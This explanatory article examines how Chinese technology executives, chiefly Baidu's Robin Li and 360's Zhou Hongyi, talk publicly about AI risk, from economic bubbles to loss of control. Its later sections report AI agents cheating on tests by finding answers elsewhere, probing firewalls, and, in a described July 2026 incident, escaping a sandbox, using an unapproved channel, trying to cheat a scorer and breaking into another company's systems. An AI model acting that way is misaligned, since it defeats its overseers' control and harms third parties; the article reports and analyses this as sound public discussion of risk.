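# What Chinese technology executives say in public about the dangers of AI

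## The speakers, their companies and where they speak

The heads of China's AI companies have spoken in public about the dangers of artificial intelligence since at least 2017. They do so at product launches and state-run conferences, around the yearly political meetings in Beijing, and in interviews and online videos. One founder doubted that machines would ever match the human mind, while another now says that AI systems will certainly escape their operators' control. Others worry mainly about workers, or about China moving too slowly. Their companies make some of the world's most widely used AI models, so it matters what they believe and what they are willing to say. Foreign readers may find this hard to work out because "AI risk" covers several different dangers and Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security".

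### The speakers

"Executive" here means someone whose words can commit a company: a founder, a chairman or a chief executive.

Robin Li (Li Yanhong) founded Baidu and is its chairman and chief executive. Baidu operates China's largest search engine and sells advertising, cloud computing and its Ernie AI models. Daily Times described Baidu as an AI "national champion" whose efforts the central government endorses.

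Zhou Hongyi founded 360, a security-software company that has moved into AI. In October 2026, the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) published a long interview with him, *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*. He said that 360 would compete in two markets, agent platforms and AI security, and would not compete to build the largest models. The company sells an office assistant, Nano Work, and has built a system that searches for software vulnerabilities autonomously.

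Kai-Fu Lee ran Google's business in China before founding Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm, and later 01.AI, a start-up that sells AI systems to companies. Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) is one of the rotating chairmen of Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, phones and the AI chips that Chinese companies use in place of American ones.

Two of the speakers are from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. Jack Ma co-founded it and was its chairman until 2019. He has mostly stayed out of public view since 2020, when officials in Beijing derailed the share offering of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group (Fortune, 2025). *Alibaba’s Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans* (Ding, 2025) reports one of the occasional remarks he still makes. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, presents the company's current plans.

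Tang Jie is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and a founder of Zhipu AI, which sells the GLM models. He is more a researcher than a manager, but his statements matter because he is a founder. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which releases its models for anyone to download, and he says very little in public. He attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private business leaders in February 2025, but he was not among the six executives whose remarks Fortune listed.

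DeepSeek's staff speak in public more often than its founder does. At the 2025 World Internet Conference, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the company, said that technology companies should act as guardians of humanity (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Chinese tech leaders spotlight AI future at World Internet Conference*). At the 2026 conference, the research engineer Gao Xi discussed the hazards of open-source models. Neither sets company policy, and either may have been giving a personal opinion, so quotations from researchers should include their job titles. The same applies to Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on the Qwen language models.

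### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Speakers set different standards for it, and Zhou accuses American companies of lowering theirs. He says they used to mean a machine as brilliant as Einstein and now mean only AI that, with agents attached, does better than an ordinary person. Superintelligence, which Alibaba calls artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than people. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

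An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with software or other tools, under little supervision. Zhou compares the language model to a brain and says the agent adds hands and feet. Recursive self-improvement means AI builds better AI, which is then even better at building AI. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The speakers usually call such models "open source".

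### Four things that "AI risk" can mean

Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong* (失控), means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. It ranges from small incidents to a system that no one can shut down. As a small example, Zhou warned in March 2026 that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent nicknamed "lobster", might hallucinate and delete everything on a computer's C drive, the Hong Kong agency 中評社 reported in *龍蝦”爆紅 小心AI或出現幻覺全刪C盤*. An AI system doesn't need desires to meet this definition, because an agent without any could still do damage while carrying out an assigned task. Kai-Fu Lee's reassurance to an audience in 2017 that AI programs have "absolutely no desire to preserve their lives" (HKU 2017) therefore doesn't rule out loss of control.

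Zhou uses *shikong* more loosely. He applies it when bad people lead the agent astray, when the model errs at random, and when the agent pursues its assigned goal by means that nobody wanted. Most English-speaking specialists would call the first misuse, meaning harm done by people who deliberately use AI for bad ends. The distinction affects the remedy, because a perfectly obedient system can still be misused. Computer attacks are the usual example of misuse. The security firm Qi An Xin said in November 2026 that advanced models could find a network weakness and turn it into a weapon in hours, a process that once took months, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026).

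AI can harm jobs and society even when it obeys its users and they mean no harm. Chen Deli expects AI to displace many jobs within ten or twenty years. 世界新聞網's *360集團周鴻禕：未來全球將誕生百億個「龍蝦」智能體* (2026) reported that Zhou told a forum in Beijing that people who are bad at managing agents may become AI's dependants. Not every speaker treats such changes as a danger. Liu Qiangdong, founder of the retailer JD.com, told the 2025 conference that robots had replaced 90 percent of the former workforce at a sorting centre, and he presented this as good news.

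Executives also warn of commercial failure, in which a company or the whole country backs the wrong technology or arrives late. In 钛媒体's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出*, Zhou predicts that the makers of large models will ruthlessly finish off traditional cybersecurity companies. This is a warning about AI in a sense, and executives give many like it. But the natural response is to adopt AI faster, while a person afraid of losing control of AI might want to slow down. A headline that says only that a Chinese founder "warns of AI risk" could refer to either danger.

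### One word for safety and security

English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) pointed out. In engineering, according to 赵 (2026) in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), a terminology proposal from Wuhan University, safety concerns whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security concerns whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the new name signalled a new emphasis on crime and national security. Ordinary Chinese translation uses *anquan* in both names.

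In his October interview, Zhou said "AI的尽头是安全问题", literally "what lies at the end of AI is an *anquan* problem". *Anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety". Zhou sells cybersecurity, so if the word means "security", he is saying that AI leads to his own line of business, while if it means "safety", he is warning about the nature of AI itself. The context supports both readings. Just before this, he called 360 a company that does both *anquan* and AI, where the word can only mean the security business. But he was also talking about whether AI will escape its operators' control, which is central to what English speakers call AI safety. An English translation that uses only one of the two words loses part of what a Chinese listener hears.

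Official translators have used both "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese word. The English version of China's main risk guidelines, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think-tank paper uses "security" throughout the passage on public fears about AI, even in the discussion of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

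*Anquan* also has a political sense. A set of Chinese standards for generative AI lists 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top (China Media Project, 2025). Company staff also use the word when discussing content. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, named "information content *anquan*" as a pressing difficulty, meaning whether AI-written material is accurate and fits human values (龚, 王 and colleagues, *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展*, 2026).

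The ambiguity of *anquan* sometimes comes from the dangers themselves, which can overlap. 赵, the Wuhan terminologist, describes an attacker who slips a false software update into a self-driving car and changes what it perceives. The break-in is a security failure, and the resulting crash is a safety failure. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using another existing word, *anbao* (安保), for security. Executives have shown no sign of adopting his proposal, and a company that sells protection against hackers has little reason to.

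### Where they speak

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference has met in Shanghai since 2018. According to South China Morning Post's *China wants to be the world leader in AI* (2018), the government organised that year's meeting in response to a Communist Party congress's call for AI to power the economy. Robin Li told the audience that AI was becoming the economy's new motor, as Yicai Global's *AI to Drive Modernization, Baidu CEO Robin Li Says at WAIC* (2018) reported. Jack Ma's speech, in the transcript *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, opens with a greeting to Li Qiang, then the Party secretary of Shanghai and now China's premier. Ma also expressed worry and confusion about the technology, along with hope. Speakers who offer a remedy can say more about the dangers. Zhou attended in July 2026 as a representative of the security companies and talked about the growing dangers of agents,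 according to 界面's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026). The headline attributes to him the claim that AI companies now compete on deployment and on *anquan*.

The World Internet Conference meets in Wuzhen, in Zhejiang province. It was first held in 2014, and the latest drew about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions, according to *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Executives there tend to speak to the government's chosen theme. In 2025 Eddie Wu expressed full confidence in a state plan for AI devices and agents to reach 90 percent adoption by 2030. In 2026 the theme was open source, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that only open source could spread AI widely. In *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*, 赵 (2026) collected what speakers said there about *anquan*. Fang Rong, who chairs the telecoms company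 ZTE, said that the faster AI runs, the more it needs a seat belt, then described ZTE's own procedures for data protection and network defence.

Executives who talk about human control of AI or about cybersecurity at Wuzhen are following the premier, so doing so is not daring. In his 2026 keynote there, Premier Li Qiang urged that humans stay in control of intelligent machines, The Standard reported. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that he also promised to respect other countries' "legitimate cybersecurity concerns".

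The Two Sessions are the yearly meetings, usually in March, of the national legislature and of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a state advisory body. Members submit proposals, so they have most reason to raise dangers the government could do something about. Zhou sits on the CPPCC, which also gives him a reason to speak carefully.

An executive launching a product has reason to mention dangers that the product can handle, or at least ones that won't put off buyers. Much the same is true at business forums. *Experts, execs stress responsible AI* (Cheng, 2024) reports that at the Boao Forum in 2024, a vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek predicted that its model would soon catch up with GPT-4 in Chinese, then called for more attention to social risks and ethics.

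Long interviews give executives more time to explain and qualify their views. Zhou's lasted nearly two hours, with a host who has known him for almost thirty years. TMTPost put three of his boldest lines at the top, and his view that a loss of control today would probably not be catastrophic appears much further down. Executives can also reach the public directly through personal video accounts, without a host or editor. Zhou issued his OpenClaw warning in a video, where he also mentioned that he was building a "lobster" that would be easier to keep.

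### An early example: Shenzhen, 2017

The heads of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent shared a stage at the China IT Summit in Shenzhen on April 2, 2017. The fullest English account, CGTN's *Chinese Internet leaders get real with AI*, was updated in June 2018, but its photo captions date the event to 2017, as does China Daily's *China's three tech tycoons discuss future of AI in Shenzhen* (2017). CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, presented the three as unusually frank about AI's weaknesses.

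Robin Li said that it would take "a long, long time, if ever" for AI to beat human intelligence. He rejected the idea that AI means building an electronic brain, since people hardly understand their own brains. He also thought machine-learning algorithms were still at an early stage. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), the head of Tencent and no relation to Jack Ma, kept mostly to facts. He said that to succeed in AI, a company needs a use for it, large amounts of data, computing power and talented people, and that its ambitions will fail if any of the four is missing.

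Jack Ma wanted machines to think in their own way, just as a car does not walk on two feet. He was unimpressed by AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten a Go champion the year before, and called its success "a humiliation of humans". He said that people are sad when machines do their jobs better, and that machines should be partners.

Most of these weaknesses were not dangers. Li described technical limits, and Pony Ma described commercial failure. Only Jack Ma mentioned harm to people, and he meant harm to their work and their pride. A second report on the same summit, in The News International, is almost entirely optimistic. In it, Li forecasts fast growth for 20 to 50 years, and Jack Ma says there is no need to worry about the internet's effect on traditional business. Pony Ma says that programs left to explore and make mistakes could work things out "far exceeding our imagination".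 He was describing an opportunity, though a safety researcher might see a cause for concern.

Neither account mentions any of the three discussing loss of control. Jack Ma discussed it at Wuzhen that December. According to TechNode (2017), he said humans can control machines because machines lack the souls, faith and values that humans have.

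## Robin Li's view that stagnation is the greater danger

By May 2023, six years after the Shenzhen summit, Robin Li had a chatbot to sell, Baidu's Ernie Bot, which had been released that March. On May 18, he told the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin that innovation brings uncertainty, but that the greatest danger for humanity is stagnation, when people stop inventing and progress ends. *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC* (Ma, 2023), a China Daily report, paraphrases him in English, so his own words may have been a little different.

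He has kept to this view. In Paris in May 2024, he said his fear was that AI was "not improving fast enough", NBC Bay Area reported. On November 17, 2026, he spoke in Shenzhen at the business summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). He said that avoiding risk too much could stifle creativity and that policymakers should try to minimise risk instead of restricting the technology, according to UDN's *APEC工商領導人峰會登場 百度董座：AI應用將重塑生活* (2026).

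### Testing the argument

The Tianjin argument runs roughly like this:

1. Invention brings uncertainty, and some of the results may be harmful.
2. A society that stops inventing is in danger too.
3. The danger in stopping is greater than the danger in carrying on.

Conclusion: people should carry on inventing.

Few people would dispute the first premise. For the second, Li's best evidence is road deaths. He said at APEC that more than a million people die in traffic accidents every year, and that driverless taxis have a safety record about ten times as good as human drivers'. ITHome's *百度李彦宏：无人驾驶出租车安全记录大约是人类司机的 10 倍* (2026) reported both figures without explaining how he worked out the second. Baidu runs a robotaxi service in 28 cities, and a fair comparison would need human drivers on the same streets in the same weather. If Li is right, replacing every human driver with such cars would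 prevent something like 900,000 deaths a year. Those deaths would continue if people gave up on inventing the cars.

The third premise is much harder to establish, because it depends on the worst thing that invention could do. A one-year delay to all AI would surely lead to fewer than the full 900,000 deaths, since no one could replace every car in a year. Even at that figure, with about eight billion people alive and counting only lives, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about one in 9,000. Someone may reasonably think that a delay would not lower that chance at all, or would raise it by letting a more reckless developer get ahead. Either view needs an argument beyond the dangers of stagnation.

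Even if all three premises are true, they only show that AI development should not stop. Someone could agree with the whole Tianjin speech and still want to slow down the most capable general-purpose models, or to develop driverless cars and medical tools before autonomous general systems. To use the argument against either position, Li would need a fourth premise, that going slower is nearly as bad as stopping.

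Baidu's own cars are a counterexample to that premise. Hong Kong gave the company's robotaxi service its first pilot licence for autonomous vehicles in November 2024. The cars started on the airport island, then expanded to the nearby new town of Tung Chung and later to urban districts, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reported. By Baidu's count, they had covered more than 230,000 kilometres there without an accident by the end of May 2026. At APEC, Li set minimising risk against advancing the technology, but in Hong Kong the technology advanced even though the authorities restricted it to minimise the risk.

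### What he has said about rules and control

Li also supports regulation. Five weeks after Tianjin, he spoke in Qufu at the Nishan Dialogue, an offshoot of the World Internet Conference. *Building secure, trusted AI* (Ma, 2023) reports that he called for legal frameworks, institutions and ethical standards, as well as mechanisms for experimenting and correcting course, and said that developers should give priority to preventing risk. According to *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses 'See Eye to Eye'* (Lv and Liu, 2023), he said that makers of large models should build in tolerance for flaws and a way to fix them, so that regulation and development stay in balance. Zhou Hongyi of 360 spoke at the same event and posted a photograph of himself with Li and the head of Alibaba's cloud business, saying that the "three pals" agreed. Lv and Liu attribute the statement that models must be "controllable"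 to Zhou, not Li.

Trial and correction is a sensible policy for most technologies, and it explains how people might live with the uncertainty that invention brings, which the Tianjin argument does not. But it works only when someone notices the error in time, can stop it, and survives it. Those conditions hold when a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not when people lose control of an AI system, because by definition they can no longer stop it.

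He has said less about international rules. At APEC he said that faster progress may come with risks and that the United States, China and other countries face a similar dilemma, according to UDN's *APEC工商領導人峰會登場 曾毓群談電池創新、李彥宏聚焦AI應用* (2026). In that account he named no particular risk and proposed no joint limits. His proposals for cooperation came the next day, after Xi Jinping's speech to the summit, and were about access to AI. He wanted countries to help spread driverless cars under higher safety standards, reported etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service. Baidu had just opened an exchange for tokens, the small units of text in which companies meter and sell the use of language models, and he also wanted a trusted global platform for trading them.

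### How far away he thinks AGI is

Li's forecast matters to his argument because there is less reason to slow down now if human-level AI is a long way off. In Paris he said that other people were talking about AGI in two or five years, but "I think [it] is more than 10 years away", which means mid-2034 at the earliest. He defined AGI as AI that is as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter. He said that the most powerful models of the day were far from it and that "we don't know" how to get there.

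That last admission weakens Li's forecast, because someone who doesn't know the route can't be confident about how long it is. Still, his position was softer than in 2017, when he wondered whether AI would ever beat human intelligence.

He does not appear to have given a new date for AGI since then. The closest is his guess, at a Harvard Business Review conference in October 2024, that it would be 10 to 30 years before AI displaced human jobs. Asia Financial's *99% of Players in AI 'Bubble' Will go Bust* relayed the remark from the technology site The Register. Under the ordinary definition of AGI, the two forecasts are nearly the same.

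Both are now about two years old, and Baidu's own products show how much has changed since. In November 2025 Li said that AI wrote 52 percent of the company's new code and that he wanted it to write 80 or 90 percent, HK01 reported. By May 2026, according to a Baidu press release (2026), its coding agent Miaoda had generated 90 percent of the code for the Miaoda app. Another Baidu agent, DuMate, could read a screen, operate software and process files. HK01's *8歲也能寫APP？* (2026) reported from the launch that a third agent, Famou, had topped MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and come first on nine of its 15 hardest problems.

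None of these systems is as smart as a human in every area, and companies choose which benchmarks to advertise, so Li could still be right about 2034. But programming and machine-learning engineering are the skills used to build better AI, so progress in them affects the date more directly than progress in, say, making videos. Li based his forecast on how far the best models of 2024 were from human intelligence, and the models of late 2026 are closer.

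### The bubble

The danger Li names most often is economic. In November 2023, a month after Baidu released its latest AI model, he called building such models an "enormous waste of social resources", according to the headline of Confino (2023), *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’*. Since then he has usually spoken of a "bubble", though he has used the word for rather different problems.

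When Li spoke of an AI bubble in October 2024, he meant that too many companies were making AI. He compared them to the internet companies of the 1990s and said that about one percent would become huge and create a lot of value. He called a bubble healthy because it removes fake innovation and products that the market doesn't want, according to VietNamNet's *CEO Baidu*. A year later, he was worried that chipmakers were taking the largest share of the money, which he called unhealthy and unsustainable. According to am730's *百度李彥宏回應AI泡沫質疑 指產業正轉為健康「倒金字塔」企業要立於不敗需用好AI*, he said that in a healthy industry, models would create ten times the value of the chips they run on, and applications a hundred times. He thought the industry was already moving that way.

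By November 2026 Li was less hopeful, and he was talking about AI's customers. Asked at APEC to describe the state of AI, he called it "urgent". He said most companies were not earning more after adopting AI, and that if this did not change, the fear of a bubble "could well become a reality". CNA's *Head of China's Baidu warns of AI 'bubble' ahead of APEC talks* reported these remarks alongside a warning from the head of the International Monetary Fund that a loss of confidence in AI investments could threaten financial stability worldwide.

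Li cited no survey to support his "most", according to CNA's account. World Journal's *APEC會議科企發聲 百度李彥宏：AI恐吹起泡沫* (2026) reports that Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, similarly told the summit that few applications had made money after four years of heavy investment. Two executives agreeing is only modest evidence, but their claims are somewhat more credible because they were admitting a weakness in a market they both sell to.

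Li has both warned of an AI bubble and argued for continued investment. "You just cannot stop investing" while the technology changes this fast, he told a summit in Dubai in February 2025 (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). At APEC he wanted the industry to turn from the race between models towards practical uses, which is also where Baidu hopes to make its money. When he warned of a bubble, he also said that no one could stop the overall trend, according to 21st Century Business Herald. His warning applies the stagnation argument to business, because in both cases the danger is that AI won't change enough.

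### Agents, builders and sellers

Li had explained the weak returns five days earlier, on November 12, at Baidu's annual conference in Beijing. He said that companies that get nothing from AI have replaced the motor without redesigning the factory, and that no company becomes more competitive overnight by using a few AI tools. According to UDN, he said companies need to rebuild themselves around agents and "digital employees" in sales, customer service, research and operations.

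This may be right, but it would be hard to prove wrong. Whenever a company adopts AI and earns no more, Li can reply that it didn't reorganise enough. A proper test would compare companies that rebuilt themselves with similar ones that didn't. What he offered was the example of Baidu, in figures that ITHome (2026) reported from the hall:

| Inside Baidu | A year earlier | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
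| Daily active agents, on average | 5,000 | 37,000 |
| Tasks that agents completed in a week | 84,000 | over 1 million |

A daily active agent is one that works and delivers results on a given day. Li proposed the measure in May 2026 to replace token counts, which he said measure cost rather than value. He predicted that the world would eventually have more than ten billion such agents. Dividing one row of the table by the other gives about 17 tasks per agent per week at the start and 27 at the end, so most of the growth in tasks came from running more agents.

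Li is right that the new measure is closer to value than a token count, but it doesn't measure profit, since an agent can complete many tasks that earn nothing. On the eve of the APEC summit, Baidu reported its sixth straight fall in quarterly revenue. Li blamed "headwinds in online marketing" and pointed to "tangible results" from AI. Weak consumer spending in China has hurt advertising, so the fall doesn't show that the agents are useless, but Baidu's results don't yet prove his theory either.

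His account of jobs has changed more than his account of bubbles. In Tianjin he said that large models would create new jobs and would not reduce employment. In October 2024 he said that people should prepare for the change, which he put 10 to 30 years away. In November 2026 he said that jobs will not disappear but will converge on two kinds, "builders" who create new things and "sellers" who deal with other people and win their trust and affection. According to HK01's report of the speech, he reasoned that the job was the basic unit of the industrial age, while the task is the basic unit of the age of AI. He expects a company to become a network of tasks, in which fixed boundaries between posts will only get in the way.

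The number of builders and sellers may fall steeply even if both kinds of job survive, so "jobs will not disappear" is less reassuring than it sounds. Li gave no figure for how many of either a company would need. In May he had told chief executives that agents meant they could recruit an unlimited number of digital employees, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】百度李彥宏：AI時代度量衡或為日活智能體數(DAA)，而非Token消耗* (2026). He also wants companies to extract what their staff know from experience and store it on a shared platform, where competitors can't poach it. This may well make a company stronger, but employees whose experience is already on the platform will find it harder to ask for a raise.

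### The case for his emphasis, and what it leaves out

The best case for Li's view starts from what people can observe. Companies can check this year whether AI has raised their profits, and cities can count crashes. There is no such record of machines smarter than people escaping control, because none exist yet. If such a machine is more than ten years away, an executive who spends his time on present failures is working on problems he knows something about. Putting AI to use could also bring large benefits, such as safer roads. Prime's *Глава Baidu рассказал, в чем заключается реальная ценность ИИ* (2026) reported that Li told the APEC summit AI could speed up the discovery of new drugs.

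His preference for applications might even reduce some of the dangers that worry safety researchers. If Chinese companies worked on driverless taxis and port logistics instead of competing to train ever larger models, they would build systems with narrow purposes and measurable results. Such systems seem unlikely to cause humanity to lose control of its future. Baidu says, for example, that Famou raised productivity by 6.31 percent when it assigned 404 jobs to 82 injection-moulding machines.

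But the argument depends on which applications he means, and since 2026 he has mostly meant agents. He made "self-evolution" the theme of Baidu's May conference. He said agents are changing from tools that respond to commands into systems that learn from their surroundings, improve themselves and carry out complex tasks on their own initiative. He also said an agent like Famou can evolve without limit, as long as its results are verifiable and feed back into the system. He called the change an unprecedented opportunity. A safety researcher might use nearly the same description to explain why loss of control is a danger. Famou's improvement is much narrower than recursive self-improvement, but a system that does well on a machine-learning test has some of the skills that recursive self-improvement would require.

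Economic warnings don't address this concern, because a company can profit from a system it barely controls. Li's remedy for weak returns also increases the risk, because it gives more agents more freedom to act in more parts of a company. His prediction that AGI is far off is reassuring only about the most extreme version of the problem. An agent doesn't need human-level intelligence to delete the wrong files, and when thousands of agents work together, one agent's mistake may spread before anyone notices.

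In 2024 Li thought that chatbot reliability was largely a solved problem and that users could basically trust chatbots, VietNamNet reported. He was judging their answers to questions, but a small error rate matters more when an agent acts. At Baidu's current volume, one error in a thousand would mean about a thousand botched tasks a week. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, was more willing to discuss this at APEC. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reports that he was more excited than Li about the technology but said that safety would become a crucial challenge as robots entered more real-world settings.

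Li could answer much of the objection with his own idea from 2023, a mechanism for finding and correcting errors. Baidu could now try it on 37,000 agents a day. In November he announced how many tasks they complete, but the ITHome and HK01 reports of the speech include no figure for how often an agent did something nobody had asked for, or how long it took a person to notice and stop it.

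## Zhou Hongyi's view that AI will certainly escape control

Zhou Hongyi of 360 often talks about agents that do things nobody asked for. In his October 2026 interview with TMTPost, he said that AI is certain to escape control and that the only question is how much harm follows. He compared AI to a pet. If a mouse escapes, the owner loses only the mouse, but an escaped tiger or mastiff is dangerous.

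TMTPost's introduction to the interview lists four facts as Zhou's grounds for certainty that AI will escape control. In the transcript, Zhou concludes only that these facts together give AI great destructive power. He then describes three ways in which AI fails, which are his reasons for expecting that power to go astray. The two claims need separate arguments, because a powerful system might still do what its owners want, and one that doesn't might be too weak to do serious harm.

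### Four facts about AI's power

Zhou begins with the change from language models to agents. He thinks people can tolerate a language model's mistakes, such as inventing facts or faking the data in an article. An agent's mistakes do more damage because it can press buttons and operate a production line. Through software interfaces, it can already reach the systems of companies, governments, factories and cities.

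AI has also become good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in. Zhou's example is Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic. He says such systems work faster and more cheaply than people and find flaws that people can't. He calls this a turning point because even the best hacker needs a flaw to exploit. Once an agent that can program has found one, writing the attack code is easy.

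His third fact is that developers can now copy a hacker's skill. They distil the experience of human attackers into an agent, then run as many copies as they like. A human hacker who scores 100 out of 100 is rare, Zhou says, but someone with an AI hacker that scores 80 can make a thousand copies that run around the clock. He thinks people won't be able to withstand these automated attacks.

The last is recursive self-improvement. Zhou concedes that nobody has a mature method for it yet, and relies on what OpenAI and Anthropic have said about their internal work. He compares it to the evolution of viruses, which change whenever people produce a new drug. AI might evolve in a good or bad direction, but he expects it to improve faster than people can understand or manage.

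The evidence for these four claims is uneven. Anyone can watch an agent act, and few specialists would deny that AI now finds software flaws. But 世界新聞網's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？* (2026) cites an assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute that found Mythos could break into only small, weakly defended systems on its own. Later models may do better, but the finding is evidence against the claim that people are already defenceless. AI hackers can be copied, but a thousand copies of one will tend to share the same blind spots. Self-improvement, at least in the strong form that worries Zhou, is a forecast, and he needs it only to show that the danger will grow.

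### Three ways to go wrong

Misuse is the simplest of Zhou's three routes to failure, and he says it is not the AI's fault. He thinks defenders can prevent it, which seems optimistic given his own example of a petty criminal with a thousand expert hackers.

Another route is random error. Zhou complains that people think of AI as ordinary software, which computes the same answer every time. A language model calculates with probabilities, so chance affects its output and can produce a hallucination. He prefers to call AI a "species", and says that nobody would describe a person as an atom just because people consist of atoms.

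The route to losing control that worries Zhou most begins with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. Developers give every agent a goal because an agent without one would be useless. Zhou argues that a strong enough goal overrides the moral training that developers add afterwards, which he likens to political education classes in Chinese schools. He also compares the override to disaster films, where respectable people are looting supermarkets within a week of the power and water failing. If an agent has to do ten things to reach its goal, one of them may conflict with human interests. He calls this kind of failure philosophically unavoidable.

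The agent doesn't need to be conscious to do any of this. Training favours whatever steps raise the score, whether or not the system experiences anything or bears anyone ill will. Zhou says that in 360's own tests, an agent that finds the answers in another folder will look them up before it tries to solve the problem. He also retells an American science fiction story about an AI that has to make ballpoint pens, runs out of resources and decides to eliminate the people who compete for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a well-known version with paperclips. Zhou adds that an AI told to stop global warming might come to treat humanity as one of the variables.

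Zhou gave no figures for the answer-hunting tests. He also said that when OpenClaw agents got into a company's internal network, some probed the firewall and others tried to operate the database, probably as a means to some other end. These anecdotes are useful, but only 360 can check them.

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is better evidence, because outsiders examined it. During a security test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026) summarises an investigation by people from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups. They found that agents stuck on hard problems had swapped information through an unapproved channel and looked for ways to cheat the scoring program, behaviour that led to the attack.

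Zhou called the incident a goal-driven loss of control and denied that AI had "awakened", according to *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (每日热点资讯, 2026), much of which promotes 360's products. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, interpreted the incident similarly, telling a forum in September that a model with no malice can behave destructively to finish a task, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现* (2026). Zhou suspects American companies of exaggerating such incidents for publicity, but he said in October that the underlying problem was real.

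Zhou overstates one claim, that every model people train today tends to use any means to reach its goal. An agent that copies answers when they are available has shown that it will cheat, but not that it would use any means at all. His remark that a goal gives an AI "will" doesn't help his case, because it invites an argument about what a will is.

Lianhe Zaobao's first article gives a stronger version of the argument, which assumes only that people's instructions are incomplete, as they nearly always are. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy some files normally also means that it shouldn't delete important ones or leak private ones. No score can cover every such condition, so a system that pushes hard for a high score will sometimes break one that the score left out.

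### From certain error to certain loss of control

Zhou's three routes explain why an AI system might act against its operators' intentions, but the operators have lost control only if they can't promptly stop it. If an agent deletes the wrong file but stops when its owner tells it to, the owner is still in control.

The Chinese word, *shikong*, is ambiguous. According to Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Chinese writers had not yet defined it for AI. In general use, it can mean that a thing no longer works according to rules or people's wishes, or that people have lost the ability to manage it. "AI will certainly *shikong*" is much easier to defend in the first sense. When TMTPost's host asked Zhou whether he meant the same thing as the American companies, Zhou said his meaning was slightly different.

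Suppose that an agent seriously departs from its instructions once in a million tasks, and that a company's agents complete a million tasks a week, about as many as Baidu's do. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such departure is about 63 percent in the first week and over 99 percent after five weeks. If staff promptly stop 99 out of every 100 departures, it takes a hundred times as long, or roughly ten years, for the chance that at least one has got past them to exceed 99 percent. With many companies running agents, this would happen much sooner.

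Zhou is probably right that some AI systems will escape their operators' control, at least for a while. The July incident arguably counts already, since the agents had entered another company's systems before anyone stopped them. He has also begun to fill the gap in his argument. According to *周鸿祎说AI来不及踩刹车，人类真能hold住AI吗？* (数码选购课, 2026), he said in November 2026 that people should fear the lack of time to brake more than the error. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, so it is a weak source for his exact words.

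But being certain that AI will escape control doesn't help much in judging the danger, which depends on how often control fails and how bad the failures are. Another airliner will certainly crash one day, but people still fly because crashes are rare and aviation survives them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, complains that nobody can confirm or refute the percentages that some researchers give for human extinction, 世界新聞網 reported. Zhou's prediction has a similar problem because it includes no date and no minimum size of harm. If nothing terrible happens next year, he can say that AI has escaped control in small ways and that the serious escape is still to come.

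Zhou himself doubts that a loss of control today would have very serious consequences, and says that the greatest danger is uncertainty about what a capable agent will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Lianhe Zaobao summarises it, supports his view of present systems. It counts a loss of control as full only if people would find it extremely hard or impossible to regain control, and it concluded in February that AI systems did not have all the abilities this would take. A system would have to keep working for a long time, hide what it was doing and obstruct attempts to shut it down. Small escapes may be a warning, but a full loss of control isn't certain just because they become common.

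Zhou's doubt about grave harm may not last long. He said that if self-improvement turns out to be powerful and AI overtakes hackers with IQs of 120 or 130, many of today's stories could become real in two or three years.

### How his view changed

He has used that interval before. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zhou said that ChatGPT would probably develop a self-awareness that threatened humanity in two to three years (Shi, 2023, *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*). That period ended in February 2026, and by that summer Zhou was saying that people should worry about AI even though it was not conscious.

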